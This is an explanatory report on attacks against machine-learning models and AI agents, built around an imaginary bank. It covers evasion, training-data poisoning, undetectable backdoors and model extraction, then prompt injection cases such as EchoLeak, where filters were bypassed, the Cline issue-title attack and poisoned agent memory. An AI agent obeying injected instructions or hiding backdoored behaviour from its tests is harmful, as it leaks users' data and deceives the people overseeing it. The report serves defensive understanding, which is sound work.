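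Attackers can combine all three preferred methods. Bieringer and colleagues mention malicious dependencies among the notable real incidents. A dependency is a package of someone else's code that a program needs in order to run. Such an attack on the imaginary bank might go as follows.

1. A criminal emails a volunteer who maintains a small library for preparing training data. She types her password into a fake login page.
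2. The criminal logs in as her and publishes a new version of the library. It works exactly as before, but it also copies any passwords and access keys that it finds.
3. On Sunday night, the bank's retraining job automatically downloads the new version. The malicious code runs with the job's own permissions, so it can read months of card transactions and the keys to the bank's cloud storage.
4. Retraining finishes normally, and on Monday the model passes its usual tests.
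5. Days or weeks later, a stranger reading the library's code notices the extra lines and warns its users, or the bank sees someone using its keys.

By then the bank has lost its keys and perhaps its customers' records. It also has to consider whether the criminal used the keys to alter the training data, which would turn an ordinary theft into a poisoning attack. The criminal needed no knowledge of machine learning to get in. The bank could have avoided the download by fixing the library at a version it had already checked, a standard precaution in ordinary software.

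An attack like this could also be missing from counts of AI incidents. The bank's security team would probably record it as credential theft, and a journalist might describe it as a data breach without mentioning the model.

### When a robust model is worth the cost

If attackers mostly use ordinary methods, organisations may do better to spend their money on ordinary defences. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) argues that most of them should. Training a robust model, one that an adversary cannot easily fool, takes specialist knowledge and 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, and the model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

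Their argument rests on a comparison of expected costs. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *p* the fraction of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. An ordinary error costs *cₙ* and a successful attack costs *cₐ*. Raff and colleagues assume pessimistically that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. In their equation, an attack on the robust model succeeds only as often as that model makes ordinary mistakes. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

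*cₙ*(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *cₐp* = *cₙ*(1 − *p*)(1 − *A* + *z*) + *cₐp*(1 − *A* + *z*).

The left side is the ordinary model's expected cost per prediction, and the right side is the robust model's. If both kinds of error cost the same, the equation reduces to *z* = *Ap*. Raff and colleagues give the example of a 95% accurate model that faces attacks in 1% of its predictions. A robust version can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth building.

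The cost of training makes the condition stricter. If *D* is the extra cost per prediction, and both kinds of error still cost the same, the robust model is worthwhile only if an error costs more than *D*/(*Ap* − *z*). Suppose the robust model in the example loses half a point of accuracy and adds one cent to the cost of each prediction. It is then worthwhile only if an error costs more than about $2.22. If it loses more than 0.95 points, it is never worthwhile.

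However, the two kinds of error often have different costs. Raff and colleagues note that an honest borrower who receives a loan by mistake may return the money, or a court can make him, while a criminal may already have moved it abroad. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model can lose about 8.7 points of accuracy under the first equation, instead of 0.95. A bank could reasonably accept such a model, but a company sorting its own documents would not.

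Raff and colleagues also sort attacks by how much the attacker knows and whether a cheaper defence exists. A model trained only on public data is an unlikely target for theft, and outsiders will have trouble fooling one that only employees can use. Tools outside robust machine learning can help with some of the remaining attacks. Cryptographic signatures can reveal whether someone has altered a dataset, and differential privacy can protect training data by limiting how much a model can reveal about any one person.

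Signatures would not protect the bank from poisoning by its own customers, because their odd purchases are genuine, unaltered transactions. Raff and colleagues mention fraud detection as a case where customers may be adversaries, so the bank is closer to their exceptions than to the average company their recommendation is meant for.

### Attacks that nobody records

The calculation depends heavily on *p*, and incident databases are a poor guide to it because they omit attacks that nobody notices. With equal error costs, if the bank estimates that 1% of its inputs are attacks when the true figure is 5%, it will reject any robust model that loses more than 0.95 points of accuracy, although it should accept a loss of up to 4.75 points.

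Attacks on models are probably under-recorded. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes that data leaks and privacy breaches already fit established response practices, but that organisations lack clear ways to detect model theft, adversarial inputs and attacks on a model's integrity, or to trace the attacker. Mink and colleagues' interviewees were not looking for such attacks. Organisations that do find one may keep quiet to protect confidential information, and the EU's reporting duty applies only where there is specified harm, so other compromises can remain private.

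In the 2022 survey, 17% of practitioners said that someone had got around one of their AI systems. Grosse and colleagues presented this as the first published estimate of incidents that the media had not covered. The practitioners claimed roughly as many incidents as some databases hold in total, but few of these were clearly attacks on a model. Grosse and colleagues concluded that such attacks were less common than ordinary security incidents.

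Under-recording probably also distorts the comparison between types of attack. Ransomware attackers reveal themselves when they demand payment, and phishing victims complain when their money disappears. Someone who copies a model through its public interface has good reason to hide it, and the owner sees no loss. Phishing would therefore dominate the records even if model extraction were fairly common. This makes the records weak evidence that other attacks are rare, although they are good evidence that ordinary methods cause a great deal of damage.

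Still, the possibility of hidden attacks is not evidence that there are many. A database would be empty if attackers were skilful enough to avoid detection, but also if they had never tried. The limited access that practitioners reported in the 2023 survey and the resources needed to optimise an attack make it plausible that nobody has tried to attack many systems this way. Raff and colleagues' advice to start with ordinary security suits these systems, particularly since stolen passwords and compromised packages threaten organisations whether or not they also face subtler attacks.

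An organisation with an exposed model can better estimate how often it is attacked by checking a random sample of inputs, including those the model classified with high confidence. If the bank's investigators examined 1,000 randomly chosen payments and found no manipulation, they could be about 95% confident that less than 0.3% of all payments were manipulated. This assumes they would recognise a manipulated payment, which is difficult when the attacker has designed it to look genuine.

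## How an attacked model keeps running while its answers go wrong

Investigators can miss a manipulated payment because the bank's servers process it like any other. It arrives in the right format, the model does its usual arithmetic, and an answer goes back in a few milliseconds. In a silent failure like this, a system keeps running and reports no error while its outputs are wrong or harmful. A conventional dashboard would show the bank's operations team whether the servers are up, how long they take to respond, how many requests return errors and how many payments arrive. An attack on the model may change none of these figures, because none of them depends on whether the answers are right.

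### Evasion and the decision boundary

A toy version of the fraud model with only two features shows how evasion works. Let *x₁* be the amount of a payment in hundreds of dollars and *x₂* the distance from the cardholder's home in hundreds of kilometres. The model computes

*z* = 0.4*x₁* + 0.6*x₂* − 3

and converts *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). The bank's limit of 0.9 corresponds to a *z* of about 2.2. On a graph of amount against distance, the payments for which *z* is exactly 2.2 form a straight line. This line is the decision boundary. The bank declines everything on one side of it and approves everything on the other.

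A thief 300 km from the cardholder's home tries to spend $1,000. The model computes *z* = 4 + 1.8 − 3 = 2.8, which gives a score of 0.94, and the bank declines the payment. He tries again with $800. Now *z* is 2.0, the score is 0.88 and the payment goes through. The model computed both scores correctly, but it contains only a line that separated most past frauds from most past genuine payments, and a fraud can fall on the wrong side of that line.

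The thief could have changed less. His first attempt was (2.8 − 2.2)/√(0.4² + 0.6²), or about 0.83 units, from the boundary, and the shortest way across was to cut the amount by slightly more than $46 and the distance by slightly more than 69 km. With more features, each change can be smaller. Lowering *z* by 0.6 using the amount alone takes a cut of 1.5 units, or $150. If the model had 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.4, he could get the same result by changing each one by 0.0015 units.

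An image has many thousands of pixels, so changes too faint to see in each one can add up to a different answer. In laboratory examples that Siva Kumar and colleagues collected in 2019, noise added to an X-ray made a model classify a normal scan as abnormal, and altered characters made a translation system leave out a word. The boundaries between such models' answers are curved and hard to draw, but the attacker still aims to cross them with a small change.

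A successful fraud appears on the bank's dashboard as a payment processed without an error. The cardholder is the first to suffer, and may not notice for weeks. MITRE's (2023) fact sheet on its ATLAS catalogue mentions an attack on a tax authority's facial recognition system, with losses of over $77 million. Taxpayers presumably bear such losses, although they never chose the system. Yet only two of the organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed in 2020 named evasion as the attack that would hurt them most.

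### Poisoning and the training loss

In an evasion attack the model stays the same, whereas poisoning changes what it learns. During training, an algorithm looks for the set of numbers, written *θ*, that minimises the loss, a measure of how badly the model's scores fit the labels. For *n* clean records, the average loss is

*L*_clean(*θ*) = (1/*n*) Σ *ℓ*(*f_θ*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*),

where *f_θ*(*xᵢ*) is the model's score for payment *i*, *yᵢ* is its label and *ℓ* is the penalty for the gap between them. If an attacker adds *m* records of his own, the algorithm minimises a different function:

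*L*(*θ*) = (1 − *α*) *L*_clean(*θ*) + *α* *L*_poison(*θ*), with *α* = *m*/(*n* + *m*).

The algorithm finds parameter values that give a low total loss without distinguishing between the two terms, and the engineers see a training run that finished normally.

Even a tiny share *α* can matter, because the attacker can concentrate his records where he needs them. Suppose the bank's data include 100 large gift-card orders placed late at night with a certain shop, 95 of them fraudulent. If the model gives all such orders the same score, the loss function commonly used for such scores is lowest at 0.95, so the bank declines them. A criminal then places 15 such orders with his own cards and disputes none. Now 95 of 115 orders are fraudulent, the best score falls to 0.83, and the bank starts approving them. In a dataset of a million records, his 15 orders make *α* about 0.0015%.

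Testing may not reveal the problem. Engineers normally hold back some of the data to check a new model, and if they draw the test set from the same weeks, it will probably contain a few of the criminal's orders. These are correctly labelled "genuine", because he paid for them, so the model scores higher on the test for having learned what he wanted it to learn. On Monday the dashboard looks normal, and the first people harmed are the cardholders whose stolen cards are then used to buy gift cards at night.

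Indiscriminate poisoning, which makes a model worse at everything, is easier to notice, provided that someone is measuring accuracy against reliable labels.

### Tay, a poisoning that everyone saw

In the best-known case of poisoning, the failure was easy to see. Microsoft released its Twitter chatbot Tay in March 2016 after building in filters and testing it with a small group of users, but Tay was soon posting offensive messages. Microsoft took it offline and apologised. As The Next Web (2016) reported, the company blamed a "coordinated attack" on a "specific vulnerability" but did not explain the vulnerability.

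Siva Kumar and colleagues classify the case as poisoning because Tay learned from some of its past conversations, so abusive ones affected what it wrote later. Anyone with a Twitter account could take part. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of MITRE's case records, describes how users exploited Tay's "repeat after me" command. According to the same record, Tay later used offensive language with people who had not provoked it.

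Tay repeated some insults on command and posted others unprompted, and these are two different failures. A chatbot that repeats what it is told to is working as designed, however unwise the design, and attackers do not need to poison its training data. Only the unprompted insults suggest that Tay had learned from its attackers. Without a technical explanation from Microsoft, it is hard to know how many of the offensive posts were of each kind.

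Tay may also have given people a misleading idea of what poisoning looks like. A financial technology company that recommends products told Siva Kumar and colleagues that it feared inappropriate recommendations like those in the attack on Tay. But Tay's output was public and obviously offensive, so readers objected within hours. If someone poisoned the company's recommendations to favour a slightly worse savings account, each customer would see one plausible suggestion and have no reason to complain.

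### Why a backdoored model passes its tests

A backdoor is even harder to notice because it does nothing until its trigger appears. MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue, notes that attackers can plant one through training data, sometimes without changing any labels.

Before an organisation accepts a model, it usually measures the model's accuracy on a set of test inputs. Let *q* be the share of those inputs that contain the trigger. The measured accuracy is then

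*A*_test = (1 − *q*) *A*_clean + *q* *A*_trigger,

where *A*_clean is the accuracy on ordinary inputs and *A*_trigger the accuracy on inputs with the trigger. The buyer doesn't know the trigger, so *q* is normally zero and *A*_test equals *A*_clean. An attacker who keeps *A*_clean at its usual level will pass the test even if the model gets every triggered input wrong. If the trigger happened to occur in one test input out of 100,000, the measured accuracy would fall by at most 0.001 percentage points, which nobody would notice.

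In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that a poisoned model can keep its clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on ordinary inputs. They trained language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and poisoned 0.1% of the text used for pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of web text. They used only clean data for post-training, the later stages that turned the models into agents able to run commands on a computer. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one.

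When the trigger was ordinary text that a user's request might contain, the largest poisoned agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and agents trained on clean data never produced it. Such a backdoor would first harm the user whose computer runs the command.

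These success rates are higher than the chance that a single attempt succeeds, because an attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues justify this measure on the grounds that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker would need to succeed only once.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the success of a poisoning attack depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their percentage of the training data. If an attacker needed a fixed percentage, they would have to write far more text for a large model than for a small one.

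They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and double that amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

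Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Using 300 test passages, they compared the perplexity of the generated text, roughly how unpredictable each token is, with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly deteriorated. With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

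The gift-card example suggests part of the explanation. Genuine late-night orders from the same shop would counteract the criminal's 15 purchases, but a million grocery payments would make little difference. Similarly, if a trigger phrase almost never occurs in clean text, adding more clean text gives the model few examples that contradict the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

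Smaller experiments followed the same pattern. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, training the existing model further, to switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

Benchmarks also did little to reveal these backdoors. In one model with 6.9 billion parameters, the language-switching backdoor changed accuracy on eight standard tests by no more than one percentage point. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with and without 100 poisoned examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The poisoned version scored 75% on a test of easy science questions and the clean version 50%, so a buyer choosing between them by that score would have picked the one with the backdoor. The test had only 100 questions,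 and both versions did worse than the original model. The researchers think the poisoned version may have benefited from more varied training data.

The main result concerns producing gibberish, a very simple behaviour that is easy to teach and measure. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours such as writing insecure code. Souly and colleagues did not show that their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and simulated post-training removed most of the language-switching effect.

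Hu and colleagues have since shown that a more harmful backdoor can survive post-training, although only in models with up to 4 billion parameters. Most of their experiments used about 100 million tokens of poison, compared with Souly and colleagues' 420,000. At their lowest poisoning rate, about 500,000 tokens, the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model. Larger models were easier to attack, whereas size made little difference in the gibberish experiment.

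Getting 250 documents into the training data is harder than writing them. Developers filter the web pages they collect, and an attacker can't be sure which pages will remain. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies attackers who post text in website comment sections, and estimates a 0.13% chance that such a comment ends up in the final dataset. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to post on roughly 100,000 to 1 million pages, which could be done with software that posts comments automatically.

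### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Better testing cannot always solve the problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. The paper's example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. It can then charge applicants to make tiny changes to their applications, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount, so that the bank approves the loan.

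In their definition, honest training produces a classifier *h*. A dishonest trainer produces a different classifier *h̃* and a key. Anyone with the key can take an input *x* and compute a nearby input *x′* to which *h̃* gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell *h̃* from *h*. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

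Their first theorem applies to any training procedure and to buyers who can only send queries to the model. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on this assumption, although nobody has proved it. The trainer attaches a checker for digital signatures to an ordinary model. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. The checker treats part of each input as a possible signature on the rest and overrides the model's answer if the signature is valid. Testers have practically no chance of coming across a valid signature in ordinary inputs. Even someone who sees several backdoored inputs cannot make a new one.

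A buyer who inspects the model itself may notice the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. Their second theorem deals with buyers who can examine everything, including the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data but tampers with the random numbers used in training. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, provided that certain problems about high-dimensional grids, known as lattices, are hard to solve. Some cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption.

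This second guarantee is narrower, covering a method called random Fourier features, which uses a network with a single hidden layer whose weights are set at random and then stay fixed. A related construction for another simple network depends on a different assumption. Neither result covers the deep networks that most organisations use, whose weights all change during training, and Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept. The construction also has a weakness for the attacker. Because the same key works for every input, a person who sees one altered input next to its original can work out how to alter others.

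Both theorems concern a trainer who controls how the model is made. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only contribute data has less power. If training on labelled examples installs a rule for recognising triggers, the training procedure has learned that rule from the examples, so a defender with the model's weights and just as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. Poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard to learn. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this argument.

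The result is of limited help to an organisation that does not yet know it has been attacked, because it assumes the defender already has representative examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor. Those examples may come from red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, or from an investigation after an incident. Kaneko's proof concerns how to reconstruct a trigger rule from such examples, not how to detect that a backdoor exists.

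### Correct answers that give something away

An extraction attack copies a model without making it give wrong answers. The toy fraud model contains only three numbers: 0.4, 0.6 and −3. If the bank revealed exact scores, an attacker could make three suitable payments and solve the resulting three equations to get an exact copy. Real customers see only whether a payment goes through, which shows which side of the boundary it is on, so they would need many more attempts to build a rough copy. Larger models also have far more numbers to estimate.

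The bank's model works as it should while the attacker copies it. Copying changes neither the model's answers to customers' payments nor which answers are correct, so a chart of accuracy, false alarms or missed frauds would show no change even if the bank knew the correct answer for every payment. The attacker's queries may slightly change the mix of inputs, but researchers copied the credit-risk model described earlier with so few queries that the same number of payments would be hard to spot in a bank's daily traffic.

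Copying a model harms its owner first, because a competitor or criminal now has something the owner paid to develop. No money leaves the owner's account, and the original still works. One large retailer told Siva Kumar and colleagues that it would worry if someone reverse-engineered its proprietary algorithm, but it might never find out.

Attacks that infer private data also work through queries, but they harm different people. Membership inference works because models often fit their training examples more closely than new ones, so an unusually confident answer can suggest that a person's record was in the training data. In model inversion, the attacker looks for the private value that best explains the model's answers.

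Siva Kumar and colleagues describe several such experiments. In one, researchers used a model based on a survey about risk-taking and how people like their steak to infer whether each of 332 respondents had admitted to infidelity. The same researchers reconstructed faces using only a person's name and access to a facial recognition model. Online workers could then pick the person out of a line-up with 95% accuracy. In another study, researchers predicted the main procedure that hospital patients had undergone. The victims may never have used the model or known that it contained information about them.

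Organisations worry about attacks that leave a model's accuracy unchanged. In the 2020 interviews, model extraction, model inversion and membership inference together received 13 votes as the most damaging attack, which was almost half of the answers and more than poisoning received.

### Expected and actual signs

Researchers have rarely asked practitioners what signs of an attack they would look for, so the expected signs below are partly inferred from what practitioners said about their fears and tests. For example, the interviewee in Mink and colleagues' study who thought that altering an input required a break-in would presumably expect an intrusion alert. The actual signs below describe a typical attack, and a clumsy attacker may leave more obvious ones.

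| Attack | Expected sign | Actual sign | Who is harmed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | An intrusion alert or a burst of errors | A normal response with a wrong answer, perhaps followed by a complaint weeks later | The person the model should have protected, such as a cardholder |
| Poisoning | Obviously bad output, as with Tay | A normal training run, followed by mistakes on one kind of input | People affected by those mistakes |
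| Backdoor | A failed acceptance test or a malware warning | Normal test scores, with failures only when the trigger is present | The user or organisation relying on the model |
| Model extraction | A break-in or a large transfer of files | Correct answers and some extra queries | The model's owner |
| Inference of private data | A breached database | Correct answers to queries that look ordinary | People whose records were in the training data |

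## How attacks on AI agents unfold

An attack can make a model give a wrong answer or leak information. An attacked AI agent can do harm more directly because it sends messages, runs programs and moves money, and its final answer to the user may still be correct. For example, the imaginary bank might set up an agent to handle disputed card payments, using a language model rented from a supplier. The agent can read the disputes inbox, look up transactions, email merchants and save notes for later cases.

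### Instructions and data in the same text

A language model works on one long sequence of tokens, called the context. At each step, the agent's software joins the bank's rules, the employee's request, any emails or documents it has retrieved and the results of earlier actions into this sequence, and the model predicts what should come next. Labels can mark where each part begins, but they are only more text. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent security, traces prompt injection to this design, in which the model has no built-in, verifiable way to tell which parts of the context are authorised instructions.

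Databases once had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for something like a name, and badly written software runs it. Programmers can prevent this by keeping commands strictly separate from what users type. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that no such check works reliably for language models, because natural language has no fixed structure to test. Training a model to give priority to the operator's rules makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

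An attacker who can't talk to the agent can use indirect prompt injection, which means leaving text where the agent will find it. The text may be in an email, a hidden part of a web page, a shared document or the description of a tool. Between July and October 2026, the security company Ox Security examined more than 540,000 open-source components, including MCP servers, which are programs that give agents access to tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 22% of the MCP servers the company flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions. This figure covers only the suspicious servers, so it doesn't show how common the problem is among all MCP servers.

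Injected text can come from a supplier as well as from a criminal. As part of its measures against abuse, Alibaba Cloud had been sending prompts to ask AI agents for local data and their operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company said it would stop. An organisation that trusts its suppliers to keep attackers out may not expect a supplier to send these instructions itself.

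### One email, from the inbox to the outside world

A fraudster who wants a cardholder's payment history poses as a merchant and emails the bank's disputes inbox. The table shows how the agent handles the email and what the bank's access records would contain at each step.

| Step | What happens | What the access records show |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The agent opens an email that asks about a payment. Further down, the email says that replies must include the cardholder's recent transactions, now and in future cases. | The agent's account opened an email in an inbox it may read. |
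| Reasoning | The model produces a plan for the reply that includes the fraudster's request as part of the job. | Nothing, because planning requires no permission. |
| Tool call | The agent looks up three months of transactions. | The agent's account queried a database it may query. |
| Memory write | The agent saves a note that this merchant should always receive the transaction history. | The agent's account added a note to its own store. |
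| Outside effect | The agent emails the transactions to the fraudster. | The agent's account replied to a merchant, as it does all day. |

The agent then tells the employee that it has answered the merchant's question, which is true. Nobody has stolen a password, and an investigator who checks only the agent's answer will find no mistake.

Security specialists call a program, such as an AI agent, a confused deputy when an outsider gets it to use its legitimate authority for the outsider's purposes. A researcher at Ox Security told Infosecurity Magazine, "The agent already has the permissions it needs." Xu and colleagues note that when a model has tools, a manipulated prompt can cause incorrect actions as well as incorrect text.

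The records can also point to the wrong person. Some agents have their own accounts, but others use the identity and access rights of the employee who gave them the task. If the bank's agent did this, the records would show an employee emailing a customer's transactions to a stranger. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want incident reports to state which identity the agent used for each tool call.

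Permissions still limit the damage. If the bank's agent could not send transaction data outside the bank, the fraudster's email would have achieved little. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, calls the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". The bank's agent has all three. Removing one would make it safer, but the agent needs each of them to settle disputes with merchants.

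### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security found this combination in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. To exploit the flaw, known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), an outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot to follow. When the employee later asked an ordinary question, Copilot might retrieve that email along with confidential material. The instructions made Copilot put the confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's software automatically tried to load the image, it sent the details to the attacker.

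Microsoft had defences against several parts of this attack. As Reddy and Gujral describe, a classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, but the researchers worded the email as a request to its human recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed a less common way of writing them. Another rule blocked images from unapproved sites, so the researchers sent the image request through an approved Microsoft service. The email also told Copilot not to mention the email. The employee would have noticed only what looked like a broken image.

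Copilot had opened only files that the employee was entitled to open. The researchers objected that an "underprivileged email" from outside should not be able to reach privileged data at all, as TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports. The official severity ratings also differ on this point. In the record published by GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, Microsoft scores the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scores it 7.5. Only Microsoft assumed that the harm could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter data slightly.

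Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies published the details on 11 June. Customers did not have to install anything, but they could not repair the flaw themselves during the four months before the fix. Organisations that expected a patch got one, but Microsoft decided when to release it, and customers could not inspect it.

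Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a customer. In the same record, an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated 14 June 2025, lists exploitation as "none". Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, but its only known use was the researchers' own demonstration, so it was a vulnerability rather than an incident.

Customers would have had trouble finding an attack like this in their own records. A related flaw, ShadowLeak, let a crafted email make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a user's Gmail inbox and send what it found to an attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the data left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's computer monitoring might show no trace. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no public evidence that it had victims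 either.

Blocking one route of attack leaves others open. In June 2026 Microsoft catalogued SearchLeak, a set of three linked bugs in Copilot's enterprise search. The Next Web reported that an attacker could steal a victim's emails and files if the victim clicked once on a link to a genuine microsoft.com address, without entering a password. A filter that looks for suspicious addresses would probably have let the link through.

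### The Cline release of February 2026

In the clearest 2026 case, someone caused an unauthorised change on other people's computers. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the account of Cline, the company involved, which makes an AI coding assistant. In December 2025, Cline added an agent, built on Anthropic's model Claude, to sort the bug reports ("issues") that users post on the software platform GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could post an issue, and the agent could run commands on the temporary machine where it worked. An attacker could therefore write an issue title containing instructions that led the agent to run the attacker's commands.

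The agent's machine shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the nightly job that built new releases of Cline. An attacker who controlled the agent could replace files in the cache. The nightly job, which had access to the credentials for publishing Cline's software, would then load them. The agent's access had looked modest because it had no permission to change Cline's source code.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it on 1 January 2026, but got no response. He published his findings on 9 February in *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. Cline then tried to cancel the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong one for npm, the public registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. On 17 February someone used the exposed npm credential, which was still valid, to publish a new version of Cline's command-line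 tool.

According to the primary advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the release installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source program, on the computer of anyone who installed or updated the tool during a period of about eight hours. The rest of the package was identical to the previous version. The advisory rates the severity as low because OpenClaw is not malicious. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays greater concern, because OpenClaw is itself an AI agent with full access to the system. The release was downloaded about 4,000 times, but automated systems also download packages, so fewer developers than that may have been affected.

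The evidence that a prompt injection exposed the credential is strong but circumstantial. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* shows that an account called "glthub-actions", a name easily mistaken for GitHub's own automation, opened and closed test issues on 31 January. Snyk, a security company, lists suspicious cache failures in Cline's nightly jobs from that day until 3 February. According to the AI Incident Database, Khan says he tested the flaw only on a copy of the project. Cline's post-mortem does not identify the attacker or quote the issue that carried the instructions.

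If this reconstruction is right, the harmful release came 17 days after the harmful text. Removing the agent on 9 February closed the original vulnerability but did not stop the attack, because the attacker had already stolen a credential. Ordinary breaches also involve stolen credentials, but this attacker obtained his through an agent that was open to the public. The advisory mentions a "compromised npm publish token" but not the agent.

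Cline did not own the model and could not retrain it, but it could change the agent's access. Rizwan concludes that the arrangement was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands.

### Poisoned memory

In the bank's case, the note that the agent saved may do the most lasting damage. Many agents store facts and past experiences so that they can work faster and adapt to their users. When a new task resembles an old one, the software retrieves the relevant notes and adds them to the context, where an instruction from a stranger's email looks like something the agent learned from earlier work.

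Suppose the fraudster's email arrives on 3 March and only asks the agent to save the note. The agent sends nothing unusual that day. On 14 April the same "merchant" asks about another cardholder, in an email with no hidden instructions. The agent retrieves the note and sends the cardholder's transactions. An investigator who examines the April email will find it harmless, and the bank may already have deleted the March email. Scanning April's messages for injected text would not help. Installing a new version of the model would not help either, because the note is in a separate store.

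An attacker may not need direct access to an agent's memory to poison it. Xu and colleagues describe experiments in which ordinary queries planted harmful entries that took effect when the agent later retrieved them. A few entries could succeed often while hardly affecting the agent's performance on other tasks. In another kind of attack, the stored entry is a record of an apparently successful past task, which the agent then imitates. Such a record contains no obvious command for a filter to catch. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) includes poisoned memory among four attacks on agents that research teams demonstrated within ten days in July 2026. These demonstrations show that the method works, but not how often criminals use it.

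Instruction files can have a similar effect. Coding agents follow standing instructions in files such as AGENTS.md whenever they work in the folder that contains them. In October 2026 the company Forever Security claimed to have found a malicious AGENTS.md file in the downloads folder of a customer's computer. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the file contained instructions for the agent to install malware and send out session tokens, the strings that keep a user logged in. The company says it intervened before any meaningful damage occurred and does not know how the file got there.

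The claim comes from a company that sells security services, but its researchers reproduced the attack with two widely used agents, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code. They also say the developers have nothing to patch, because the agents are supposed to follow AGENTS.md files.

Organisations may also delete the evidence of a slow attack before anyone notices it. The EU's AI Act requires them to keep certain logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a gradual compromise may go unrecognised for longer than that.

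### Errors passed from one agent to another

Organisations often divide a job among several agents. At the bank, one agent could summarise incoming emails, a second could decide what each case needs and a third could issue refunds. If a fraudulent email claims that the bank has already approved a refund, the first agent might write "refund approved" in its summary. The second agent receives the summary from another part of the bank's own system, without the original email, and passes the case to the third agent, which issues the refund.

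None of the agents did anything that looks wrong by itself. The first summarised an email, the second acted on a summary and the third carried out an approved request. Pustozerova and colleagues describe incidents in which every component works as expected and the weakness lies in how the components interact. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this weakness. Injected instructions can also spread between agents, since one agent may copy them into its messages to others.

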